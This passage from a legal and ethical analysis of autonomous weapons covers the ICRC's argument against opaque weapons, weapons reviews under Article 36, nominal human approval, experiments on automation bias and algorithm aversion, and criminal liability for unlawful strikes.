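The laws of war do not mention opacity, but the ICRC argues that they already forbid some opaque weapons. Its argument has roughly these steps:

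1. A user who cannot foresee a weapon's effects cannot direct it at a specific military objective or limit its effects as the law requires.
2. Using a weapon in that way is indiscriminate, which the law forbids. If the problem arises in the weapon's normal or expected use, the weapon itself is unlawful.
3. Some opaque weapons leave their users unable to foresee the effects.
4. Some opaque weapons are therefore already unlawful.

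The first premise is plausible for a soldier who fires over a wall into a street she cannot see. If she hit only enemy troops, it would be by luck. But foresight comes in degrees, and the ICRC itself asks only for "a reasonable degree of certainty". A commander can also limit some effects without understanding the software. If she releases a drone with twenty minutes of fuel over a stretch of sea where the only ships are enemy warships, it can hardly hit a fishing boat, whatever its software does. The limit has to be independent of the software, because a boundary enforced by the same unpredictable program would give her much less assurance.

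The second premise states an accepted rule, but that rule concerns what a weapon can do, and the argument starts from what its user knows. If an officer switches on the coastal battery knowing nothing about its trials, the ICRC would call her attack indiscriminate, because she does not know whether anything besides warships could trigger it. That is a reason to condemn her attack but not to ban the battery, which a better-informed crew could use lawfully.

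The third premise is certainly true of some possible weapons, but it is hard to say how many. The ICRC writes that a weapon is unusable if it prevents people from being able to "understand, predict or explain" its output. If lacking any one of these abilities were enough, the coastal battery would be unlawful even in the strait where its crew can predict it. But only an inability to predict the weapon supports the first premise. The ICRC also lists weapons with machine learning among those likely to be unpredictable. This is fair for a weapon that keeps learning during an attack, but less obviously true of a network that engineers have trained and then frozen, which will usually give the same answer to the same picture.

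So the argument succeeds against a narrower group of weapons than the ICRC suggests. Some of its opponents accept that it succeeds against that group. Wood writes that it would be impermissible to use a system that was "fundamentally or egregiously unpredictable". Lundgren and Wood think that weapons which learn in real time almost certainly cannot undergo the testing they would need. The harder cases are frozen networks that perform well in tests but that nobody can explain.

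### Trusting what nobody can explain

People are opaque too. A commander cannot see into a soldier's mind, yet she trusts him with a rifle because of his training and record. Wood concludes that trust does not require transparency. An opaque system that performs well under many test conditions, and does not fire when a target is unclear, could merit several of the kinds of trust we place in people.

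The comparison is fair but leaves out what happens after a mistake. William Boothby, a former Royal Air Force lawyer, argues in *AI, the Box, and the Black* (2026), an essay published by the Lieber Institute at the US military academy, that people can identify, understand and learn from a human error but may never find out what went wrong inside an AI system. Soldiers do not always know why they fired, and some lie about it, but their commanders can at least question them. Soldiers also differ from one another, while a thousand drones with the same software may all make the same mistake.

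We also rely on tools we cannot explain. *All Boxes Are Black* (2020) quotes a dilemma from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks. A cancer patient can choose an AI surgeon that cures 90% of patients but cannot explain how it works, or a human surgeon who cures 80%. Hinton asks whether the patient would want the AI surgeon to be illegal. Most people would presumably say no. But the patient chooses the risk and stands to benefit from it, whereas a family living near a military target does neither. An autonomous weapon also faces an enemy who may try to deceive it, a problem the AI surgeon does not have.

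Statistical reliability may be enough for a weapon. Commanders must already estimate expected harm under the law, and an error rate can help. *Machine Learning Weapons* (2020) argues against an unthinking rule of "the more control, the better", because machine learning might reduce casualties. On this view, a commander should prefer a weapon that rarely hits civilians to one that often does, even if only the second is well understood.

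That is persuasive if the error rate is known, but it takes many trials to establish a low one. Suppose that a weapon fails with probability *p* in each trial. Its chance of passing *n* independent trials without a failure is

(1 − *p*)^*n*

To keep this chance to no more than 5%, *n* has to be about 3/*p*. Ruling out a failure rate of 1% or more at that standard takes about 300 failure-free trials. A weapon that fails once in 200 strikes would still have about a 22% chance of passing all 300. To rule out a rate of one in 10,000, testers would need about 30,000 failure-free trials.

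Boothby worries that a system may pass its tests for the wrong reasons. Suppose every launcher in the training pictures stands on tarmac, and the network has learned to look for large vehicles on tarmac. It could pass every test that uses pictures from the same collection, and then attack a fuel tanker at an airport. An explanation might reveal the mistake before anyone uses the weapon, so explanations can be valuable even when the law does not strictly require them.

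### What users would have to learn

Wood and Rebera start with a presumption against opaque systems. Other things being equal, a commander should rely on people or on software whose workings are clear. Before using an opaque system, she needs at least a basic idea of how it works, what mistakes it might make and how serious they could be. If she lacks that understanding, she should not use the system. If she knows only a little, she should use it cautiously and limit where and how long it operates.

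Wood and Rebera also treat judgement as a resource that runs out. In their example, a commander is watching an enemy mobilise. She can handle the present threats herself, but she expects to be overwhelmed if the enemy opens another front. If neither simpler software nor her colleagues can take enough of the work, she may hand some of it, such as intercepting incoming missiles, to an opaque system. They add that someone who delegates like this should finish the day with almost no judgement left, because having much left would mean she had delegated more than she needed to.

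That last test seems risky, because a commander with nothing in reserve cannot cope with a surprise attack that evening. Exhausted people may also misjudge how exhausted they are. The advice works better if she decides early, while still fresh, which tasks to hand over. Wood and Rebera would also let her superiors take the decision away from her if she lacked the judgement to make it. They count automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output too readily, among the human weaknesses that should limit use.

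In his own paper, Wood compares the operator of an opaque weapon to a military dog handler. The handler cannot see into the dog's mind, but he has trained with it and knows when it is likely to misbehave. A stranger who bought the dog could not expect it to obey him. Wood therefore wants future operators to take part in training the weapon. They would learn what data it uses, watch it make mistakes, see how the engineers correct them, and try to trick or break it. In the field, they would decide whether it was safe to "take off the leash", and afterwards they would help to diagnose faults and have a say in any retraining. An army could not just buy a finished system and expect to use it responsibly.

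Wood acknowledges that the analogy has limits. A dog may make mistakes out of fear, whereas a machine may fail because of bad data or enemy interference, so the handler has to watch for different signs. Soldiers may also become too attached to their machines. Wood cites a report of a bomb-disposal soldier who ran about 50 metres under machine-gun fire to rescue a robot.

A neural network may give no sign before it mistakes a bus for a launcher, whereas a dog often shows that something is wrong before it bites. A handler can develop good instincts only if he finds out when the system was wrong, which is hard if the drone is out of radio contact and destroys itself in the strike. Retraining may also make some of his experience useless, and if engineers replace the software every few weeks, he in effect has to learn a new system each time. Still, his training would teach him where the system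 had failed before, and Wood stresses that a good handler knows he cannot be sure how it will behave somewhere new.

### When the enemy chooses the test

Battlefields are often new in this sense, partly because the enemy changes them. The Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge*, by two US Army officers, McKee and Colclough, describes a scenario from a 2025 symposium. The enemy puts tyres on its tanks, and the sensors of an autonomous weapon no longer recognise them as military objectives. The army then has to update the software, perhaps within hours.

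The weapon's first mistake in this scenario is failing to attack tanks covered in tyres, which does not endanger civilians. The update might endanger them, because if engineers loosen the target profile to include those tanks, it may also include a farm trailer carrying tyres. An enemy could also cause the weapon to strike a clinic, for example by placing a fake radar signal nearby.

This undermines the usual way of interpreting test results. An error rate of one in 1,000 means that the weapon failed in one of every 1,000 cases that the testers chose. An enemy who finds a case in which it fails can repeat that case as often as he likes. Camouflage and other tricks fool human soldiers too, but soldiers can warn each other in a sentence, while a weapon may need new data and retraining.

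Testers can try to anticipate the enemy's deceptions and include them in tests, but they will probably miss some, since the enemy has a strong incentive to invent new ones. The ICRC concludes that autonomous weapons are inherently less reliable in war than in peacetime. The problem is smaller for some tasks. Few civilian objects fly towards a warship just above the water at the speed of a missile, so tests of an anti-missile gun are likely to remain informative. Tests of a drone that looks for trucks in a town are much less informative, because the weather, the traffic and the enemy's disguises can all change within a day.

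### What a weapons reviewer has to know

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states to review new weapons. A state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare must determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". A reviewer may reject the weapon or approve it with restrictions, such as use only at sea.

Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, writes that more than 170 states have joined the protocol but quotes a 2019 estimate that fewer than 20 are known to review new weapons. The United States and Israel conduct reviews although neither has joined. The United States does so as a matter of policy and denies that Article 36 binds states outside the protocol. Buchan thinks the general duty to ensure respect for humanitarian law requires every state to review a weapon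 before fielding it, though less broadly than Article 36 demands.

The reviewer can be a committee or a single official. Reviewers do not have to be engineers, but Buchan says they need a good understanding of the weapon, including how its makers trained it and what the test results mean. They may need to consult the company that built it. If the company cannot or will not answer, they may have only the test results to rely on.

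Boothby expects states to treat trustworthiness as a matter of degree and to set a minimum level for each use. The level would depend on how bad a failure could be, and a system involved in a decision to use nuclear weapons might need a perfect score. He wants tests to reproduce the kinds of data and tasks that the weapon will face. He also wants testers to have a complete list of what could make the weapon fail, from hacking to a misread instruction. This is hard to achieve with an opaque system, because nobody can be sure that the list is complete.

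Even after a thorough review, the reviewer will not know where a commander will use the weapon next year, and the commander may know little about how it performed in tests. Boothby says that commanders may assume that the weapons their state issues are lawful, within any limits the review sets. Those limits must therefore reach commanders in a form they can use. "Approved for use against armoured vehicles" gives a commander very little guidance. A warning that the network was not trained on snowy scenes and mistakes one model of bus for a troop carrier would be more useful. Buchan likewise thinks that reviews should help commanders learn how to use complex weapons lawfully, as well as keep unlawful weapons out of service.

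### When retraining calls for a new review

In the ICRC's view, a state must review a weapon again after any modification that alters its function or affects its effects. This includes changes through machine learning that affect how the weapon selects or strikes targets. Under US Army policy, the original legal opinion no longer covers a weapon if soldiers substantially change its intended use or expected effects. A change of setting can matter even if the software stays the same, and Boothby says a new intended use requires fresh legal advice. An army that bought the coastal battery for one strait should therefore not rely on the old review when moving it to a busy harbour.

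It is harder to say when retraining is a substantial change. European Union law on civilian AI has a similar problem. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) explains that a "substantial modification" is a change that was not foreseen or planned for in the original assessment. The European Commission has not settled whether this includes gradual drift in a system that was expected to keep learning.

Even a small change to a weapon's software may need a new legal review, because a little retraining can affect behaviour that the engineers did not mean to alter. If they train the weapon to recognise tanks covered in tyres, for example, they should test it on those tanks and repeat the old tests with buses, tractors and ambulances before anyone uses the new version. A lawyer should review the weapon again if its performance on the old tests has changed or if the new targets bring new risks to civilians.

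McKee and Colclough doubt that the US Army's central review office could keep up with changes like this in a war like Ukraine's. They suggest letting lawyers attached to units do preliminary reviews, or having headquarters approve a basic system and commanders in the region review later modifications. This would be faster, and the local lawyers would know more about where the army will use the weapon. But they may have no engineers to consult, and they would be working beside a commander who wants the weapon immediately.

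Lawyers, however they are organized, cannot easily review a weapon that keeps learning after activation, because it may change between the review and the strike. The most widely supported proposal is to repeat reviews in the field. *Legal reviews of in situ learning in autonomous weapons* (2023) argues that the law permits such reviews only within limits, which depend on how much legal risk the weapon's ability to learn creates. A drone that learns to save fuel might not need a new review after each flight. If it can learn to identify targets differently during flight, reviewers may have assessed only the version that took off.

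## Approving a shot without deciding it

An army that cannot fully review a weapon's software can still require a person to approve every strike. This guards against the machine's mistakes only if the person can notice them. In September 2026, witnesses told the US Congress that human approval may not be enough to keep control of decisions made with AI, as Oliverio (2026) reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*.

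### What a nominal approval lacks

In a hypothetical case, a program labels a truck on a captain's screen as carrying rockets, and a drone will attack the truck only if she presses a key. Her approval is nominal if she lacks time, independent information, competence or the freedom to refuse.

Time is the most obvious of these. In five seconds she can confirm that the target is a truck, but not much else. Wood points out that soldiers using opaque systems are usually short of time and often cannot get outside information or help.

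Even with an hour to spare, she needs something to check the program against. A photograph from another aircraft would help, but the program's confidence score would not, because it comes from the same source as the claim she is checking. A commentary in War on the Rocks (2026) describes a related problem. A commander who trusts a system too much may pick the wrong target from several plausible ones. But a system can also remove options before she sees them, which leaves her unable to consider them.

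The captain may have good photographs and still not know what a rocket truck looks like under netting, or which mistakes the program tends to make. Even if she knows all this, she may feel unable to say no. Modern War Institute's *When AI Is Wrong, Will Our Leaders Know?* argues that commanders who trust their own judgement and turn out to be wrong may look negligent, while those who follow the AI can say they used the most advanced tool available. Her superiors could also order her to trust the program more than its accuracy warrants, in which case the fault lies with the orders and not with her psychology.

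A quick approval can still be a real decision. If the captain has spent all morning studying this truck and its crew, and the program only alerts her that the truck has left its shed, two seconds may be plenty.

### Approving and vetoing

Some operators have to approve each strike, while others can only veto strikes that will otherwise go ahead. An operator who can only veto is supervising an autonomous weapon, because the strike needs no further action from her. The difference matters most when she runs out of time, because the strike then goes ahead without her decision.

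Suppose a machine flags 100 targets in an hour and the operator can properly examine 60. If every strike needs her approval, the machine leaves the other 40 alone. If she can only veto, it strikes all 40 unexamined. With one flag in ten wrong, about four of those strikes hit the wrong thing. That risk may be acceptable for a warship's anti-missile gun, but hardly for a drone hunting trucks near a town.

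An operator who must approve each strike is safer only as long as she keeps to her own pace. With 40 targets waiting, her superiors may ask what is taking so long, and she can clear the queue by looking less carefully. If *n* targets arrive during a shift of *h* hours and *k* officers share the work, the average number of seconds for each target is

3,600*hk* / *n*

Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, gives the example of a human process that finds 100 lawful targets in a year and an AI system that finds 50 in a day. One officer who works eight hours a day, 250 days a year, could spend 20 hours on each of the 100 targets. She would have just under ten minutes for each target at 50 a day, 58 seconds at 500 a day, and 19 seconds at 1,500 a day. To give ten minutes to each of 500 targets a day, the army would need eleven officers who did nothing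 else.

Targets also tend to arrive in bursts, so the average is optimistic. If someone supervises six armed drones that each wait ten seconds for a veto, and four find targets at once, she has two and a half seconds per target. *Loyal Wingmen, Artificial Intelligence, and Cognitive Enhancement*, an article about pilots who would supervise armed drones flying beside them, warns that people may fail to keep up with what the AI produces. The article opposes one proposed remedy, enhancing the pilots' brains.

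### Automation bias and its opposite

Automation bias, the habit of accepting a machine's output too readily, can lead to two kinds of error. An operator may do something wrong because the machine recommended it, or fail to act because the machine gave no alert. The captain would make the first error if she approved the strike even though she could see a red cross on the truck's roof. She would make the second if she ignored a real rocket truck in plain view because the program had not flagged it.

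Following a machine's advice is not a bias in itself. If the program has been right in 95 of 100 similar cases and the captain in only 80, she should usually follow its advice when she has no other information. People also make the mistake of rejecting a machine's advice despite evidence that it is more reliable than they are, which is known as algorithm aversion.

A more reliable machine can make automation bias worse. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a review that found people made significantly more of these errors with consistently highly accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. An officer who has seen 200 correct recommendations in a row has had no practice at spotting a wrong one.

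### How often people follow bad advice

Much of the worry about automation bias in war rests on work from before 2025. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023, published in a journal in 2024), Horowitz and Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether aircraft belonged to their own country's military or to an enemy. Participants saw a partly hidden aircraft for seven or ten seconds and gave an answer. They usually then received advice that supposedly came from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

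People with the least background in AI switched their answer after AI advice about 20% of the time. The rate was 25% among people with some background and 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. However, the advice was right or wrong at random, so switching could improve an answer. The rates therefore measure how readily people relied on the AI but don't measure how often it misled them.

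*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reported more alarming results. The researchers first reminded participants that mistakes could kill children, then showed them eight pictures in about five seconds, each marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to recall which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed with them at random. Participants could then change their answer before choosing whether to fire a missile.

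In the first experiment, 135 participants reversed their answer in 58.3% of the cases where the robot disagreed. Their first answers were right 72.1% of the time, but after a disagreement their accuracy was only 53.8%. In the second experiment, run online, 423 participants reversed their answer in 67.3% of disagreements, and accuracy fell from 65.0% to 41.3%, which is worse than chance.

The task left people unsure of themselves, as Holbrook and colleagues intended. Participants also never learned whether they or the robot had been right, so they had no good way to discover that its advice was worthless. None of them had a human adviser for comparison, and the researchers say the task does not resemble real military procedures. The experiments are good evidence that unsure people will defer to a useless machine, but they don't measure how often a trained operator would.

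### What trained people do

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same aircraft task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US military academy, and compared them with 702 civilians of similar age and education from the earlier survey. Using a statistical model limited to easier rounds in which the AI was wrong, they estimate that cadets followed its advice 8.3% of the time and civilians 18.2%. Cadets were nearly twice as likely to change their answer when they read that the adviser had been extensively tested, but whether the adviser was an AI or a human made little difference to them.

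West Point's training may explain the difference, but Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot prove it. The civilians took the survey in 2022, before chatbots became popular, and the cadets knew more about AI. Cadets are not yet officers, and nobody has tested whether the result holds for long-serving sergeants.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, which would make aversion far more common than bias. This figure is hard to interpret because they counted an unchanged answer as a rejection. It seems to include people who were right from the start and had no reason to change, since the number of trials is close to the total number of easy rounds with AI advice.

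The largest military study so far, *Black Box Warfare* (2026), also found aversion. Researchers built a replica of a real targeting system and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. The abstract, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports strong algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause a lot of civilian harm. Shereshevsky, describing what appears to be the same research, writes that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from a machine. He and his colleagues found no evidence of automation bias.

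This seriously challenges the idea that soldiers will approve whatever a machine suggests, but Shereshevsky cautions that it is a single study with clear limitations. People in an experiment may take more care than a tired officer reviewing her hundredth target of the night. A lower approval rate also doesn't necessarily mean better judgement, because people may reject lawful strikes that would have saved their own side's soldiers.

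The machine made no detectable difference in a third group of military participants. Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, showed 81 Australian trainee officers short films of a stranger approaching friendly troops. The stranger might be holding a rifle or a camera, and participants clicked a mouse to shoot. Some films had labels like those recognition software produces, and some labels were wrong. The full report by Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues (2026), *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, limits the finding to fairly simple scenes in which people feel confident about what they see. With only 81 participants, the researchers could also have missed a small effect.

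The Australian trainees could look at the stranger's hands, whereas Holbrook's participants had to rely on a blurred memory. This probably explains much of the difference between the two results, because people defer to a machine when they are unsure and ignore it when they can see for themselves. If so, programs such as Lavender and Maven are a concern, because an officer may need their help precisely when she cannot see the answer herself. The Israeli result fits this explanation less well, since a targeting recommendation is rarely as easy to check as a camera in someone's hand.

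### Two accidents with air defences

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. The crew mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter. The captain had less than four minutes to decide after he first heard of a possible threat. He ordered his crew to fire, and all 290 people on board the airliner died.

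The ship's recorded data showed an aircraft that was climbing and sending a civilian identification code, but crew members reported that it was descending towards them and that they had picked up a military code. The ship's Aegis combat system had the right data, but the crew had to work out what the aircraft was, and the displays did not make it easy to see whether it was climbing. Kahn and colleagues therefore slightly overstate what the system did when they write that it had correctly identified a civilian airliner and that the crew rejected this under extreme stress. The captain made a real decision when he approved the shot, but he based it on false reports from his crew.

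During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and, less than two weeks later, a US Navy Hornet, killing three airmen in total. The Patriot system wrongly classified the Tornado as a missile that homes in on radars, apparently heading for the battery, and it received no signal identifying the aircraft as friendly. The crew had about a minute to decide and had been trained to react quickly and trust the system. A British inquiry concluded that if they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its course changed.

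Horowitz and Kahn describe the Patriot accidents as a cascade of human and machine failures. An automated aid made an error, and the army's practice was to leave the system on its automated settings. The Tornado crew's deaths are a better example of nominal approval than the airliner's destruction, because the person with authority to refuse had little time and no other source of information.

Greater trust in the machine's data might have saved the passengers of Flight 655, but too much trust may have contributed to the deaths of the Tornado's crew. An instruction to change that level of trust, in either direction, would have helped in one case and done harm in the other. Both firing crews believed that they were about to be attacked and that waiting could kill them.

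### Whether people feel responsible

People may also check less carefully if they do not feel that the decision is theirs. Dobos and colleagues describe "moral buffering", in which someone who follows a machine's advice can share the blame with the machine, or with the commanders who authorised it, and so avoid some of the guilt. This could tempt people to defer to the machine even when they suspect it is wrong.

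The experimental evidence for this is indirect. In 2012, Bruno Berberian and colleagues had people supervise a simulated aircraft with different autopilot settings. The more the autopilot did, the less control participants felt they had. They also perceived a longer gap between an action and its result, which psychologists take as a sign that a person feels less like the cause. But the study measured a sense of control, not guilt, and no one in the simulation got hurt. The Modern War Institute cites another study, in which people who relied too heavily on AI were more inclined to "pass the buck" and spent less time evaluating explanations. Relying on AI may make people avoid responsibility, or the causation may run the other way.

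Drone crews are often the counterexample, because they sit thousands of kilometres from their targets, yet many suffer for what they do. In a 2014 study, Wayne Chappelle and colleagues surveyed 1,084 US Air Force drone operators and found that 4.3% had symptoms severe enough to meet the criteria for post-traumatic stress disorder. This is lower than the 10–18% they cite for troops returning from deployment, but the drone operators had not been in physical danger. Such symptoms are not the same as guilt, and long shifts can also cause distress.

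Physical distance does not stop people from feeling what they have done, but an officer approving a machine's list may not feel the same. Drone crews may watch a man for days, help decide when he dies, and then see the body, while the officer may see only a row of coordinates. *Horizon Scan of Emerging Issues at the Intersection of National Security, Artificial Intelligence, and Human Performance Enhancement* reports that experts feared soldiers could become passive parts of an AI system, and connected the resulting alienation with post-traumatic stress. If they are right, a soldier could suffer from a decision she had little chance to influence. The experts were making predictions, however, and nobody seems to have compared the distress of people who choose targets with that of people who only approve them.

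### People also rubber-stamp each other

Generals were approving target lists without reading them long before computers wrote any. People also follow bad advice from other people, so it's unfair to blame a machine for every approval that turns out badly. The West Point cadets treated human and AI advisers almost the same way.

In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) found the same with a harder decision. For three months, 62 US military cadets worked on command exercises with either a robot or a human adviser. They then faced an imaginary war in which they had to trade soldiers' lives against civilians' lives. The adviser recommended the choice with the fewest total deaths, which meant sacrificing the civilians. About 48% of cadets moved towards that choice, and the share was nearly the same for the robot (20 of 41) as for the human (10 of 21). When the adviser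 then recommended protecting civilians instead, 28 of those 30 cadets changed their answer again. The groups were small, but there was no sign in this study that a robot sways people more than a human adviser does.

That is a good reply to anyone who thinks machine advice is uniquely persuasive, but it does less to answer the worry about pace. Shereshevsky and the lawyer Yuval Shany argue that armies have never attacked every target the law allows, partly because they could not find them all. If software finds targets faster, an army may destroy far more even when each approval is lawful and careful. Shereshevsky says this argument is theoretical and leaves open whether an army fighting a bitter war in a city would be any more restrained without the software.

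To settle whether machine advice makes decisions worse, researchers would have to randomly assign trained operators to work alone, with a machine, or with a human adviser on the same realistic cases with known answers. They would also need to test the machine alone. The machine should make mistakes about as often as it does in the field, and the sessions should last long enough for operators to get bored.

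A hypothetical example shows why measuring automation bias would not be enough. Out of 100 cases, operators working alone get 20 wrong, and the machine alone gets five wrong. Operators using the machine get ten wrong, because they accept four of its five mistakes and override it in six cases where it was right. They show automation bias, since they miss 80% of the machine's errors, but they still make half as many mistakes as operators working alone, though twice as many as the machine alone.

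But total harm also depends on the number of strikes, as it does with cheap weapons. If the machine cuts operators' error rate from 20% to 10% but lets the army process 500 cases in the time it used to take for 100, operators would make 50 mistakes instead of 20. None of the experiments above measures this effect.

### Which safeguards have helped

Better explanations have the most direct support from a military study. In the Israeli experiments, explanations made participants less averse to the machine and, according to the abstract, more thoughtful about its recommendations. Shereshevsky writes that more detailed information eliminated the gap between how participants responded to human and machine advice. But making people more willing to accept advice is useful only if the advice is good. Kahn and colleagues cite research suggesting that explanations that are too simple or too hard to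 follow can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI.

Training looks promising because of the West Point results, although no one has yet tested it by training a randomly chosen half of a group. Telling operators how well a system has done in tests probably helps, because the cadets paid attention to this. But the army could mislead operators just as easily by exaggerating the results.

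Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people think for a while before they see the machine's advice, or showing it only if they ask. In an earlier experiment by other researchers, such measures reduced overtrust among people planning healthy meals. Holbrook and colleagues did not test them on decisions to kill. Their participants had to commit to an answer before the robot spoke, and most still changed it when the robot disagreed, so asking for a first answer may not be enough. The operator might also need to write down her reasons or look at a second source.

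Officers may not regain independent judgement as soon as the machine is switched off. In the 2023 experiments reported in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, people who had worked with a biased AI kept making the same kind of error after the researchers took it away. An army that wants officers who can catch a program's mistakes may therefore need some who learned the job without it. It could also limit how many targets one officer may approve in an hour. That would give officers more time for each target, but the army would lose some of the speed it bought the program for.

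## Who answers for an unlawful shot

Suppose a commander launches an autonomous drone to find and attack military trucks along a road, and it destroys a bus, killing twelve civilians. The bus was not a lawful target, whatever she was thinking, but whether she committed a war crime depends mainly on her state of mind when she launched the drone. According to Marta Bo's *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025), nobody had prosecuted a war crime involving an autonomous weapon by 2025, so lawyers are partly guessing how courts would decide such a case.

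### What a war criminal has to intend

The two treaties that matter most here define the crime of attacking civilians differently. Additional Protocol I makes it a war crime to attack civilians "wilfully" if the attack causes death or serious injury. The Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that created the International Criminal Court (ICC), makes it a crime to "intentionally" direct an attack against civilians, even if it hurts nobody. Under Article 30 of the statute, a person intends a consequence if she means to cause it or knows that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". Lawyers usually take such knowledge to mean virtual certainty.

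The difference matters most when someone is reckless. A reckless person sees that her act may cause the forbidden harm and takes the risk without a good enough reason, whereas a negligent person doesn't see the risk but should have.

Stanislav Galić commanded the Bosnian Serb forces around Sarajevo for almost two years of the siege. At his trial, the ICTY held that someone who recklessly attacks civilians does so "wilfully", but that mere negligence is not enough. The tribunal's appeal judges took the same view in a ruling quoted by the Case Matrix Network, a legal information service. The trial judges were not entirely consistent, though. They also wrote that prosecutors must show the attacker "was aware or should have been aware" that the victims were civilians, and "should have been aware" sounds like negligence. The ICTY's digest of the case omits "or should have been aware".

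The ICC has been stricter. In the Katanga case, its judges declined to extend liability to people who foresee a risk and accept it, according to Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025). *Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Bo, Bruun and Boulanin, 2022) reports that many scholars also think Article 30 excludes recklessness.

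Bo and colleagues add that the question is not settled. "Intentionally" in the article on war crimes may not mean exactly the same as "intent and knowledge" in Article 30. Lawyers also disagree about *dolus eventualis*, a continental European concept close to recklessness, in which a person foresees a likely harm and accepts it. States may also set a lower standard in their own courts.

### One commander, four states of mind

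If the commander wants to hit the bus and sets the target profile to match buses, she is guilty under both treaties, even though a machine chose the moment of the strike. Gaeta (2024) argues in *Who Acts When Autonomous Weapons Strike?* that the strike is always legally the act of the person who used the weapon, even if it hits something that person did not intend. In practice, her guilt is hard to prove because she can blame the software.

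Suppose that she wants to destroy only trucks but is almost sure that the drone will hit a bus. Tests have shown that it mistakes every bus for a troop carrier, and a bus passes every ten minutes. Both treaties still cover her, because she knows what will happen in the ordinary course of events. Her lawyer's best argument would be that she attacked the trucks and the bus was collateral damage, much as Wood argues about the cleaner in the command centre. The prosecutor would then have to prove a different crime, which under the Rome Statute requires showing that she knew the civilian harm would be "clearly excessive" compared with the military advantage.

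The result changes if she knows of only a modest risk, say one chance in twenty that the drone will hit a civilian vehicle. A court could then convict her under the ICTY's reading of "wilfully", but not under the prevailing reading of the Rome Statute. Even the ICTY's reading would require that she had no good reason to take the risk, for instance because the buses would have stopped running an hour later. Accepting *dolus eventualis* might not change this much. In *Autonomous Weapons and the Responsibility Gap in light of the Mens Rea* (2021), Bo argued that most cases of people and machines working together would not meet even this lower standard, partly because autonomy changes the conditions in which people perceive and judge risks.

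Modest risks also add up. If the commander launches the drone 60 times with the same one-in-twenty risk each time, the probability that it hits at least one civilian vehicle is

1 − 0.95^60

This is about 95%, so she can be nearly certain that civilians will die at some point over the two months. But she is never nearly certain about any particular launch, and criminal courts judge particular attacks. An army could therefore expect a steady number of wrongful deaths without anyone meeting the ICC's standard.

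Finally, she may not understand the system at all. She honestly believes that the drone can tell a bus from a truck, because nobody has told her otherwise and she has not read the test report. At worst she is negligent, so a court could not convict her under either treaty. Bo and colleagues note that some states punish certain war crimes committed through negligence, while others treat it as a matter for military discipline.

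This gives a commander a reason not to read the test report. If she reads it and launches anyway, she has knowingly taken a risk, but if she doesn't read it, she has only been careless. Some national courts treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge, though a prosecutor would have to show that she suspected what was in the report. An army could remove the excuse by making her sign for the report's main warnings before each launch. Using the drone outside the limits set in its manual may also be evidence of what she knew or intended.

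She might also do nothing wrong at launch and then fail to stop the drone when the bus appears. Bo (2022), in *Three Individual Criminal Responsibility Gaps with Autonomous Weapon Systems*, points out that the treaties define these crimes as acts, such as "launching" an attack. Additional Protocol I does oblige states to repress serious breaches that result from failing to act when there is a duty to act. The drafters of the Rome Statute dropped a general rule of this kind, and scholars disagree about what that implies. Neither treaty makes a failure to take precautions a war crime in itself. A court would also usually have to find that she could have stopped the drone, so an operator with two and a half seconds to veto a strike may have a good defence.

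### When the subordinate is a machine

Under the doctrine of command responsibility, a superior is also criminally responsible for her subordinates' crimes if she knew, or had reason to know, that they were committing or about to commit them, and did not take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. Under the Rome Statute, a military commander meets the knowledge requirement if she "should have known" about the crimes. Because this standard is close to negligence, the doctrine appeals to lawyers looking for someone to hold responsible for what an autonomous weapon does.

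Spadaro (2023), in *A Weapon is No Subordinate*, argues that command responsibility doesn't fit autonomous weapons, because it requires a superior to have effective control over a subordinate. In the trial of Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese militia leader whom appeal judges later acquitted on other grounds, the ICC listed signs of such control, including the power to promote, remove or discipline soldiers. A commander cannot promote or discipline a drone. Buchan and Nicholas Tsagourias reply that a commander can withdraw the drone, limit its area and correct its instructions, which amounts to much the same thing. Spadaro answers that commanders make such decisions about every weapon, and nobody calls other weapons subordinates.

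Even if a drone could be a subordinate, its commander would be liable only if it committed a crime, and a crime requires a guilty mind. A drone that mistakes a bus for a truck has no intent, so there is no crime for the commander to prevent or punish. Treating the soldier who operates the drone as the subordinate does not help if he honestly expected it to hit a truck. The "should have known" standard applies only to the commander, so the soldier must still have a guilty mind. This objection to command responsibility seems decisive, and only a change in the law would remove it.

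The doctrine still covers more ordinary cases, such as a sergeant who deliberately sends drones against buses while his colonel ignores it. Courts have differed over how much the colonel must know. Malik, Nayak and colleagues (2026) point out in *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* that the ICTY's appeal judges in the Blaškić case rejected a negligence standard and required information that put the commander on notice of crimes. Under that ruling, knowing what a weapon could do would not be enough, and a fast weapon may do its damage before anyone receives a warning.

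### Developers, reviewers and officials

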